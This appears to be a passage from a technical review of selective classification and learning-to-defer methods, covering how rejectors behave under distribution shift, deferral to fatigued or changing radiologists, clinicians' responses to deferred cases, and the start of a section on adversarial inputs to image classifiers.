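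| Running cost | The filter runs on every case, the predictor only on those that pass | The predictor runs on every case; an ensemble multiplies the cost | One network runs on every case |
| When the cost of rejection changes | Move the cut-off | Move the threshold | Often retrain; a cut-off can handle small changes in coverage |
| When the predictor changes | Keep a novelty filter if the training data is the same; retrain an error predictor | Reset the threshold; retrain any learned score | Retrain the whole model |
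| Ease of inspection | Good with nearest neighbours, poor with deep density models | Good for a simple score, because the predictor's answers stay the same | Poor, because prediction and rejection affect each other in training |

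## What happens to a rejector when the data change?

When the data change, a rejector with a fixed threshold may accept more wrong answers or send people more cases than they can handle. The outcome depends on what has changed and on whether the predictor becomes less confident on the new cases.

### Inputs, class frequencies and classes

The hospital's inputs change when it buys a new scanner. The diagnosis still depends on the image in the same way, but kinds of image appear that were rare or absent in the training data. Researchers call this covariate shift. In an outbreak, the class frequencies change: more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same as before. New classes appear when patients have a disease that is not among the model's possible answers, so any answer it gives is wrong. (*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* calls new classes "label shift", a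 name that usually refers to changed frequencies.)

The same event can be a different type of change depending on the model's task. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model trained on lung scans from before COVID-19. If the model names diseases, COVID-19 is a new class. If it only sorts scans into normal and abnormal, COVID-19 is a new kind of input that belongs to an existing class.

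A novelty filter has little chance of noticing changed frequencies, because each image looks familiar. But they are the easiest change to correct in a dependent rejector. By Bayes' rule,

**odds of pneumonia now = stated odds × (odds among patients now / odds in the training data)**

Suppose pneumonia rises from 20% of patients to 50%. The odds among patients rise from 1/4 to 1, so engineers have to multiply the model's odds by 4. An image that the model gives a 15% chance of pneumonia now has a 41% chance. The model answers "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.85, which clears a threshold of 0.80, but it is right only 59% of the time. The same threshold rejects an image that the model gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, even though the true chance is now 90%. The correction requires calibrated probabilities and an estimate of the new frequency, for example from laboratory tests.

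| Change | Separate novelty filter | Dependent confidence threshold | Integrated reject output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Rejects the images if its features reflect the difference | Rejects them only if the predictor becomes less confident | Rejects them only if they resemble images it learned to reject |
| Outbreak | Accepts nearly all of them | Relies on outdated probabilities, which engineers can correct | Reflects the old frequencies and may need retraining |
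| New disease | Rejects the images if they look unusual | Rejects them only if no known disease stands out | Rejects them only if they resemble images it learned to reject |

A separate rejector trained on the predictor's errors has much the same weakness as an integrated one.

### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose the hospital's threshold lets the model answer 900 of 1,000 X-rays from the old data, and 27 of those answers are wrong. The table shows two things that could happen at the same threshold after the data change.

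| | Answers used | Errors among them | Selective risk | Cases for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 900 | 27 | 3% | 100 |
| New data, model less confident | 600 | 18 | 3% | 400 |
| New data, model as confident as before | 900 | 180 | 20% | 100 |

In the second row, coverage falls from 90% to 60%, so the radiologists receive four times as many cases. If they have time for only 200, the other 200 have to wait. The hospital could lower the threshold to bring coverage back to 90%, but the system would use 300 answers that it would have withheld under the old threshold, and more of them would probably be wrong.

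The hospital can detect this failure without any labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a limit on coverage that holds with high probability as long as the data stay the same, and treats a violation as a sign that they have changed. For example, if the threshold normally rejects 10% of images, the chance of 20 or more rejections among 100 images is about 1 in 500. At the new rejection rate of 40%, the hospital would almost certainly see at least 20.

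The failure in the third row leaves coverage unchanged, so this check would miss it. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar problem when they sheared, rotated and moved a simple two-class dataset. The larger the change, the further accuracy fell below that of an ideal rejector, because rejecting the least confident cases no longer left the easy ones. They recommend combining a rejector with better ranking or a separate check for changed data.

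### Combining confidence with novelty

A rejector that uses confidence scores misses different images from one that uses novelty scores. Applying Chow's rule to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images gives the best way to combine the two scores.

1. Let r(x) be the model's chance of error on a familiar image x, and suppose that it always errs on foreign images, such as those of a new disease.
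2. Let g(x) be the density of foreign images at x divided by the density of familiar ones, and let π be the share of foreign images in the mixture.
3. Chow's rule rejects x when its overall chance of error exceeds the rejection cost c.
4. Writing out that chance and rearranging gives: reject when **r(x) + w·g(x) > c**, where w = (1 − c)π/(1 − π).

With c = 0.2 and 6% foreign images, w is about 0.05. The next table applies the rule to four invented images.

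| Image | Risk if familiar, r | Density ratio, g | r + 0.05g | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and familiar | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.035 | Answer |
| Ambiguous and familiar | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.455 | Reject |
| Apparently clear, new disease | 0.04 | 10 | 0.54 | Reject |
| Slightly doubtful, slightly unusual | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 | Reject |

Two separate thresholds are not enough, because they would accept the last image. Its risk is below 0.2 and its density ratio is below 4, the level at which novelty alone would justify rejection, but the weighted sum of the two is too high.

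The weight also depends on the model's accuracy on foreign images. If the model is right on half of them, as with the new scanner, w falls to about 0.02. If it is more accurate on them than the rejection cost requires, w becomes negative, and novelty makes the rejector more likely to let the model answer.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the optimal rule has this linear form, with a random choice at the cut-off where necessary. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that several ways of stating the goal lead to the same class of rules. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, explain why a confidence score or a novelty score alone may not be enough. They estimate the quantities in the optimal rule, then put the estimates into it.

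Xia and Bouganis proposed an earlier combination, SIRC, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). It keeps the information in the softmax confidence that helps find errors and adds a second score that helps identify foreign inputs. Franc and colleagues show that SIRC does not combine the two optimally.

They also prove that no method can learn the best rule from familiar data alone without further assumptions. The density ratio depends on what the foreign images look like, which a collection of old X-rays doesn't show. The hospital therefore needs either assumptions about the foreign images or a sample of them, labeled or not.

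### A density ratio that does not measure novelty

Soen and colleagues' density-ratio rejection uses a different ratio, which compares an "ideal" distribution with the actual one. This ratio reflects the predictor's expected loss on an image and doesn't measure whether the image is new.

Changed data can still affect the rejector, because the ratio for an image is its weight, exp(−expected loss/γ), divided by the average weight over all images. In the earlier example, an easier kind of image has a weight of 0.90 and a harder kind has 0.41. If 90% of images are the easier kind, the ratio for the harder kind is 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 rejects it. If the two kinds become equally common and engineers recompute the average, the ratio rises to 0.62 and the system accepts the harder images. The harder images themselves have not changed, so the engineers should keep the old average or adjust the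 cut-off.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) studies a variant that reweights inputs and labels together. The variant averages exp(−loss/γ) over the possible labels, whereas the basic version averages the loss first and then applies the exponential. Suppose γ is 1 and the loss on one kind of image is always 1, while on another it is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise. The average loss is 1 for both, so the basic version gives both a weight of 0.37. The variant gives them 0.37 and 0.90. With suitably matched cut-offs, the variant never rejects a case that the basic version accepts, and it usually accepts more. But it is most lenient towards cases with rare, large losses, which a hospital may particularly want to avoid.

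### Experiments on changed data

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* compared scores on EVA, an image classifier that correctly classifies 89% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers added either corrupted copies of the photographs or pictures of objects outside the model's 1,000 classes. The table gives the average selective risk, in percent. The last column covers only coverages up to 10%, where the system accepts just its most confident answers.

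| Score | Familiar photographs | With corrupted copies | With new classes | With new classes, coverage up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 3.4 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| SIRC | 3.4 | 5.8 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 4.6 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Difference between the top two logits | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 1.0 |

In the mixture with new classes, about 34% of all answers are wrong. The highest class probability left many of these errors among its most confident answers, and SIRC did even worse, although it was designed for foreign inputs. The logit difference, which needs no additional data, left almost no errors among its most confident answers. Its advantage did not carry over to other tasks. When the test included wildlife photographs from new locations, all three methods had an average risk between 9.9% and 10.1%.

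The same researchers also tested SelectiveNet, an integrated design, by comparing its selection output with scores computed from the same network's answers. With corrupted images included, the selection output did about as well as the logit difference on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it did worse than the highest class probability.

Distance scores improve when they use the predictor's past mistakes. The method in *Know When to Abstain* divides the labelled training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, then compares a new image's distance to each group. Suppose one image is 2 units from the nearest correctly classified images and 4 from the nearest misclassified ones, and a second image has these distances reversed. An ordinary neighbour score is the same for both, because each is 2 units from its nearest neighbours. The new score is log(4/2) = 0.69 for the first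 and −0.69 for the second.

Averaged over ImageNet and three altered versions of it, the selective risk of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, was 13.1% with ordinary neighbour distances and 7.3% with the new score. It was 7.4% with the logit difference alone and 6.4% with the logit difference added to the new score. The gain was much smaller on Amazon reviews from new users, where the selective risk was 13.6% with the best combination and 13.9% with the highest class probability.

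These averages cover all possible thresholds on the changed data. They measure how well a score ranks the new cases, not what happens to a threshold chosen earlier. A score could rank the new cases well and still produce four times as many referrals with that threshold.

### A guarantee for arbitrary new inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner can limit its errors on new data, however much the inputs have changed, if it can reject cases and has an unlabelled sample of the new inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled old cases, unlabelled new ones and an error limit ε.

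1. Choose a predictor h from a fixed set of possible rules, such that h makes no errors on the old cases.
2. Search the same set for a rival rule that agrees with h on every old case but disagrees with it on as many accepted new cases as possible.
3. If the disagreements make up more than ε of all the new cases, reject every input on which the two rules differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, stop.

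Suppose each possible rule predicts pneumonia when a measurement x is above some boundary. In the old data, x is at most 2 for healthy patients and at least 5 for those with pneumonia, and h puts the boundary at 3.5. Of 1,000 new images, 300 have x = 4, 20 have x = 3, and the rest are in the old ranges. A rival boundary at 4.5 fits all the old data but disagrees with h on 30% of the new images, which is more than ε = 5%, so the algorithm rejects inputs between 3.5 and 4.5. Another rival, at 2.5, disagrees with h on only 2%, so the algorithm stops and accepts those 20 images.

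The limit on errors holds because the true rule also agrees with h on all the old cases, so it is one of the possible rivals. If more than ε of the new cases were both accepted and misclassified by h, the search would find at least that much disagreement, and the algorithm would not stop.

The algorithm also limits unnecessary rejections of cases like the old ones. It never rejects an old training case, and each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new cases, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. With so few rounds, the rejected region stays simple enough that, since it contains no old training cases, it is unlikely to contain many future cases of the old kind.

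The rejection rate on new data has no fixed limit, because sometimes the right decision is to reject nearly every case. But it is at most the rate on old data plus the total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 for identical data to 1 for data with no overlap. If the old rate is 1% and the distance is 0.3, the new rate is at most 31%.

The sample sizes are large. With n labelled old cases, n unlabelled new ones and a set of rules of VC dimension d, the guarantee uses

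**ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n**

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm rejects at most a fraction ε of future old-type cases, and it accepts and wrongly predicts at most 2ε of future new cases. A straight boundary based on nine measurements has d = 10. With 100,000 cases of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε is about 10%. Reducing ε to 1% takes about 14 million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the error cannot in general shrink faster than √(d/n), apart from constants. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a hundred times as much data, whereas about ten times as much is enough when the data do not change.

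The guarantee also assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same and that the set of possible rules contains the true one. In the example, an image from a new scanner with x = 10 is far from all the old data, but the algorithm accepts it because every candidate boundary classifies it as "pneumonia". This is safe only if a single boundary does describe the new scanner's images. If the best available rule is wrong on up to a share η of both old and new cases, no method can guarantee that errors and unnecessary rejections are both below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%.

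Rejectron is a dependent rejector because it compares the predictor's answer with those of the rivals. A variant, URejectron, looks for pairs of rules that agree on the old cases but disagree on many new ones. It is a separate rejector because it uses no labels and works with a predictor trained separately. However, its search is harder, and it may reject more cases unnecessarily.

In an experiment with handwritten letters, the classifier learned eight lower-case letters and then received a mixture that was half upper-case. A simplified URejectron, which trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, made few errors on the mixture and rejected few lower-case letters. SelectiveNet also did well without seeing any new inputs, with an error rate of 0.81% on the cases it accepted, although it rejected 46% of the mixture and 21% of ordinary lower-case letters. This change was therefore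 too easy to show that the guarantee is needed.

### The cost of computing it

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. With ε = 1%, it calls this procedure up to 100 times after fitting h. Each call can be very slow, because finding the best rule is computationally hard even for simple sets of rules.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, reduced this requirement. Their algorithm separates the inputs that the predictor labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it trains classifiers to pick out new inputs but almost never old ones. The algorithm needs only a learner that can avoid one kind of error, and Kalai and Kanade proved that no weaker learner would be enough. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a method for straight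 boundaries when the old data follow a bell curve in d dimensions. Its running time grows like d raised to a multiple of log(1/ε).

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that, without assumptions about the old data, accepting or rejecting a whole batch of a hospital's new images is no easier than judging each image. When a batch-level method rejects, it has distinguished a sample of new images from a sample of old ones, which implies a slight ability to tell single images apart. Their construction repeatedly strengthens that ability until it has divided the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain almost only new images.

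The equivalence means the two problems are equally hard. Even for straight boundaries, an efficient solution to either would also give an efficient way to learn logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which was still an open problem in learning theory in May 2026. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty for straight boundaries by letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it receives the new data.

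### Handing over in the middle of a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended Rejectron to imitation learning, in which a system learns a sequence of actions from an expert's demonstrations. For example, a self-driving car trained on dry roads might have to hand over to a human in a snowstorm. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, uses the situations the expert met and the actions they took in the old environment, but needs only the situations from the new one, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands.

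The method first finds the policies that match all the expert's old actions and selects one to act. It then chooses a small group of the others as validators, so that on nearly all the new recordings some validator disagrees with the acting policy no later than the expert would. In use, the system stops or hands over as soon as a validator would act differently. If policies choose actions at random, the system adds up small differences between them and stops when the total exceeds a limit. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task.

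The researchers tested a practical approximation in five simulated environments. They set the limit using only the old environment, aiming for handovers in at most 5% of episodes there. The last column shows what share of the performance gap between the learner and the expert the handovers closed in the new environment.

| Task | Change | Handovers in the old environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
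| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 1.6% | 51% |

This measure does not count the expert's time, so a system that handed every new episode to the expert at the start would close 100% of the gap. The pendulum was the only task in which choosing the validators carefully was clearly better than choosing them at random. In the walking task, the handovers closed only 11–14% of the gap when the loss of torque was milder or there was wind. After a single shove at the start, they closed none of it, because the later situations resembled those in training.

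Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large change in the environment could make the system stop in nearly every episode, and that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before deployment. A hospital might collect the equivalent data by having radiologists read all images from a new scanner for the first few weeks.

### When the rejector's own estimates are out of date

In deferral, a change in the data can affect both the model's accuracy and the human's. The human can also change while the data stay the same, which is a separate problem. Apart from the handovers above, few experiments test deferral on changed data, and some recent methods rely on the data staying the same.

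*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible answers instead of one, to decide when to defer. In a simple version, the hospital records the probability that the model gives to the true diagnosis on each held-out image. If that probability is at least 0.30 on 95% of the images, the set for a new image contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. The clear-cut X-ray A, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, gets a set with one diagnosis, which the system uses. The ambiguous X-ray B, with 0.55 and 0.45, gets a set with two, so the system passes it to an expert. It chooses the expert using records of which diagnoses each one confuses.

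The sets contain the true diagnosis about 95% of the time only if the held-out images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new scanner breaks this condition. X-ray C, with probabilities 0.96 and 0.04, also gets a single diagnosis, although the model is right on only half of such images.

Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply the same idea to the rejector itself. A rejector that fits the data poorly can divide cases badly between the model and the human, so theirs can return "keep", "defer" or both, and the system can be more cautious when it returns both. They report safer decisions on tasks ranging from image classification to hate speech detection.

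This helps when the rejector's estimates are visibly uncertain, as when the model and the radiologist seem about equally good. But standard conformal prediction again requires exchangeable data. If the rejector's uncertainty estimate comes only from the old scanner's images, the rejector may well return only "keep" for X-ray C.

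## What happens when the human differs from the one the rejector learned?

A rejector trained for deferral keeps deferring cases according to the human accuracy in its training data, even after that accuracy has changed. On images like X-ray D, the model is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 97%. With a consultation cost of 0.05, deferring is worthwhile if the radiologist is right more than 90% of the time. If tiredness lowers the radiologist's accuracy to 88%, the model should answer, but the rejector still defers because nothing in the image shows that the radiologist is tired.

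### Why a person's accuracy changes

Fatigue can make people much less accurate within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. But people also often improve with practice as they settle into a task.

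Automation also changes which cases people see. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer. Suppose a radiologist is right on 98% of 800 easy images and 80% of 200 hard ones, or 94.4% overall. If a model takes over the easy images, the radiologist's overall accuracy falls to 80%. A rejector that estimates human accuracy separately for each kind of image accounts for this change. But its estimates come from radiologists who read a mix of easy and hard images, and reading only hard ones may be more tiring.

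If the radiologist is always better than the model on some kind of image, or always worse, the right decision for those images stays the same however much the radiologist's accuracy varies. Tracking that accuracy helps only when the radiologist goes from being better than the model to being worse, or the reverse.

### Using the expert's recent record

Mou and colleagues let the rejector use the time and the expert's recent record as well as the image. They keep the softmax deferral loss but add it up over a sequence of cases, such as a working day. In the simpler version, the network has a separate deferral output for each position in the sequence, so the tenth case of the day has its own. The other version uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary forward from one case to the next. For each case, it combines three things:

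1. the features of the current image
2. its summary of the earlier cases
3. whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case with a known outcome

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts. Each simulated expert's chance of being right depended only on an image's position in a sequence of 50, and followed a real annotator's accuracy over a session. One annotator was nearly perfect at first and then declined sharply. Another had a brief lapse and recovered. A third improved, stayed accurate for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The table shows the accuracy of the model and expert together, in percent.

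| Method | Sharp decline | Brief lapse | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deferral | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| One deferral output per position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers reduced the recurrent network's performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. The simulated expert followed the same curve in training and testing, so the network could already predict most of the decline from the position in the sequence. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from that curve. When the researchers lowered the first expert's accuracy by 15 points for five images, feedback improved performance by 0.58 points during the dip.

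They also replayed the annotators' actual answers, which reflect the difficulty of each image as well as the time. The recurrent network's gains over ordinary deferral were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. However, only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the photographs became more than 10 points less accurate between the first and second halves of their session, and the researchers chose these three annotators from those 18.

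For chest X-rays, they measured AUROC, the chance that a random image with a given finding gets a higher score than a random one without it. When the system deferred, the simulated radiologist's yes or no served as the score. Averaged over 14 findings, AUROC was 0.792 with ordinary deferral and 0.836 with the recurrent network.

The radiologist's drift in this test was much larger than the evidence supports. Its timing came from a study of 117,402 reports, which found that trainee radiologists' first drafts needed more changes after senior review as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to an accuracy between 69.5% and 88.5%, a range based on three real radiologists. That drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until accuracy varied between 50% and 100%. The result shows that the method can follow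 an expert whose accuracy changes a lot, but it also suggests that a hospital whose radiologists vary only moderately might gain little.

On a third task, detecting hate speech, the recurrent network raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points under three invented patterns of drift. In one pattern, the expert improved with practice.

### The system learns about the expert only when it defers

Once deployed, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a radiologist who has made several mistakes, it gets no new answers that would show whether the radiologist has since recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to gather feedback.

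Feedback may also arrive late, since a biopsy can take days. In the photograph experiment, feedback added 0.36 points for the annotator with the sharp decline. Delivering it only every ten images reduced this gain to 0.15, while reversing 30% of the outcomes at random reduced it to 0.27. Delay did more harm because old results reflect how the expert used to perform, whereas the network can average out occasional errors.

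*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* builds occasional tests into its method. The available experts can change, and the system finds out only whether the option it chose was right. It sometimes ignores its own scores and picks at random from all the available options, with a probability that shrinks over time. In one version, this probability is 1 divided by the cube root of the number of cases so far, which is 10% at the thousandth case. With two diagnoses and two radiologists, each of the four options then has a 2.5% chance of being picked at random. If the system picks a radiologist who had only that 2.5% chance, it gives the result a weight of 40 to make up for how rarely it sees such results.

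Over T cases, the expected total loss exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most a constant times T<sup>2/3</sup>. The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks as T grows, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. The proof also assumes that one linear rule is best for every case. Such a rule can account for a radiologist getting tired only if the input includes a sign of tiredness, such as the time of day.

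The random choices are a bigger problem for a hospital. They include diagnoses as well as radiologists, so the thousandth patient would have a 5% chance of getting a diagnosis picked at random. The hospital would have to limit the random choices to radiologists, and the guarantee does not cover that restricted method.

In the hardest experiment, three simulated experts sorted news stories into four topics. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the others. Their knowledge and availability changed over time, and the system kept choosing experts who were mostly right.

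### When deferral itself causes the fatigue

Mou and colleagues model the expert's decline as a function of time, but a radiologist who receives more cases also tires sooner, so each deferral affects later ones. Suppose deferring a borderline image raises the chance of a correct answer by 1 percentage point, but makes the radiologist 0.1 points less accurate on each of the next 30 deferred images. The later losses add up to 3 points, more than the immediate gain, so the model should answer itself.

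Zhang and colleagues train a rejector to take this into account. It receives the image and a count of the cases the human has handled in the current session. In their simulation, accuracy first rises from a starting level to a peak, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

**accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(n − m)))**

Here n is the number of cases handled so far, m is the point halfway through the decline and k is its steepness. In one of their settings, with a session of 100 cases, the human is right about 98% of the time after 10 cases, 85% after 37 or 38 and 73% after 60.

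The rejector learns by reinforcement, with a reward for every correct answer, whether from the model or the human, and a penalty if the share of deferred cases falls outside a chosen range. Because the reward covers the whole session, the rejector can learn to save the human's attention for the cases where it helps most.

On CIFAR-100, with accuracy averaged over all coverage levels, its lead over the best earlier deferral method grew with the human's fatigue. When every method had trained on the pattern being tested, the lead was 0.8 points for a human who stayed accurate, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue. On a set of tissue images, the method also led when the human followed the decline from the 1997 mammogram study.

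All these humans were simulated, and every case tired them equally, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard cases probably demand more effort. Their simulation also leaves out recovery during a session, although the trainee radiologists' reports suggest that a midday break helps. Counting cases has the advantage of needing no feedback about the human's answers, but it cannot detect that a radiologist arrived tired after a bad night.

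### A radiologist the system has never seen

The human can also be replaced, as when one radiologist takes over from another. A rejector trained on pooled answers from many radiologists treats the new one as average, which works badly if radiologists have different strengths. If one is right on 95% of children's X-rays and another on 75%, the average of 85% is off by 10 points for both.

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra et al., 2024) gives the rejector a small set of cases that the new expert has already answered, with the true labels. One version fine-tunes a model of a typical expert on this set. Another learns to turn the set into a description of the expert, and can give more weight to the cases that most resemble the current one. For a child's X-ray, it could rely mainly on how the new radiologist read other children's X-rays. Because the description is an input to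 the rejector, the rejector doesn't need retraining when a different radiologist takes over.

A small set of answers gives only a rough estimate of an expert's accuracy. If a new radiologist reads 20 X-rays and gets 18 right, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. The method therefore has to rely on what it learned about other experts, which assumes that the new one comes from the same population. That may be reasonable for a colleague from a neighbouring hospital with similar training, but less so for a trainee if the training data contains only senior staff.

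A rejector can also know the expert without knowing their current state. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, Tailor and colleagues' method averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.9% for ordinary deferral. The simulated humans in those tests differed in how they tired but not in which classes they knew, so the method could learn little from a set of their past answers.

### How people respond to a deferred case

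Most deferral research assumes that people answer a deferred case as they would have answered it without a machine. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 198 online participants, who each judged whether 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80, but the message next to each photograph varied. The table shows the participants' accuracy, with two approximate figures derived from the researchers' averages.

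| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

Learning that the model had deferred made people more accurate. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated harder because they inferred that the photograph was difficult.

Seeing the model's prediction made people less accurate overall. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. When deferral wasn't mentioned, showing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction had less room to help. The researchers don't expect the same pattern in every task or with every kind of expert.

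The experiment also shows how hard deferred cases can be. Individual volunteers were right on 96% of photographs in the data used to design the rejector, compared with 58.4% in the experiment. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the participants were different people and the photographs were specially selected.

Clinicians responded less favourably to deferral in Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*. In an online survey, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who were based on real hospital cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the model's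 predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you".

The table covers only the decisions for which the system withheld a prediction or would have done so.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
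| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led the clinicians to give more unneeded treatments and to miss more needed ones. Withholding those predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. Overall accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree (62% versus 55%), but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

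Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Diseases with a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness might also have contributed.

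Bondi and colleagues compared deferred cases with and without a message, and each case had only one question. Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with having no AI, and their system could answer one question about a patient while deferring another. Both experiments show that a person's accuracy depends on how the system hands over the case. The answers used to train a rejector should therefore come from people working with the messages and screens of the finished system.

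### Clinical studies that replay old decisions

Bondi et al. and Jabbour et al. recorded decisions that people made under deferral, but only in surveys. Larger clinical studies often reuse decisions that doctors made earlier. Leibig, Brehmer et al. (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, did this with data from the German screening programme. Their system classifies a mammogram as normal if the model's score is below a lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above an upper one. The radiologist decides the cases in between.

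At two screening sites that had supplied no training data, radiologists found 87.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy cases. The model alone did worse, at 84.6% and 91.3%. Combining the two improved on the radiologists by 2.6 points for cancers and 1.0 point for healthy cases, and correctly classified 63% of all examinations as normal without a radiologist. The cancer percentages count only cancers that screening had detected, so the study doesn't show whether the system would find cancers that both of the programme's readers had missed.

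For the cases in between, Leibig and colleagues used the radiologists' original decisions, which were made without AI while reading all the mammograms, including the easy ones. They also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning of a suspicious mammogram. They chose this design to avoid modelling how people interact with the AI.

That interaction could be larger than the gain. Suppose half of the cancers are among the cases that go to radiologists. If the radiologists missed 11 percentage points more of these cancers than before, like the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' survey, the share of all cancers that the system finds would fall by 5.5 points, more than twice the reported improvement. Screening differs from that survey in many ways, and radiologists might instead become more alert, as Bondi and colleagues' participants seemed to.

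Comparisons of AI with radiologists also seem to depend on how researchers collect the human readings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a review of 16 studies. When radiologists read standard mammograms specifically for a study, the AI had a higher average AUROC than they did (0.87 against 0.81). When researchers used the original readings from routine screening, the AI and the radiologists performed about equally well. The studies differed in other ways too, but a rejector trained on readings made for a study could underestimate how well radiologists perform in routine screening and defer too few cases to them.

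## Can a rejector catch inputs built to fool the predictor?

A rejector can catch some inputs built to fool the predictor, but far less reliably than early results suggested. In a 2023 comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best system failed on 43% of images when the attacker knew how its rejector worked.

### Small changes, large errors

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that an attacker has changed slightly to make the predictor get it wrong. The radius is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually apply this limit to each pixel separately. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to eight levels, which people barely notice. Other radii limit the Euclidean distance between the original and changed images, or the number of changed pixels. A system is robust on an image if no change within the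 radius makes it fail.

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary network classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but only 0.2% after an attack had altered them. Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold did not help, because the network's confidence was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. The usual defence, adversarial training, searches for harmful changes to each training image and teaches the predictor to answer correctly anyway. It raised accuracy under attack to 53.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 82.7%.

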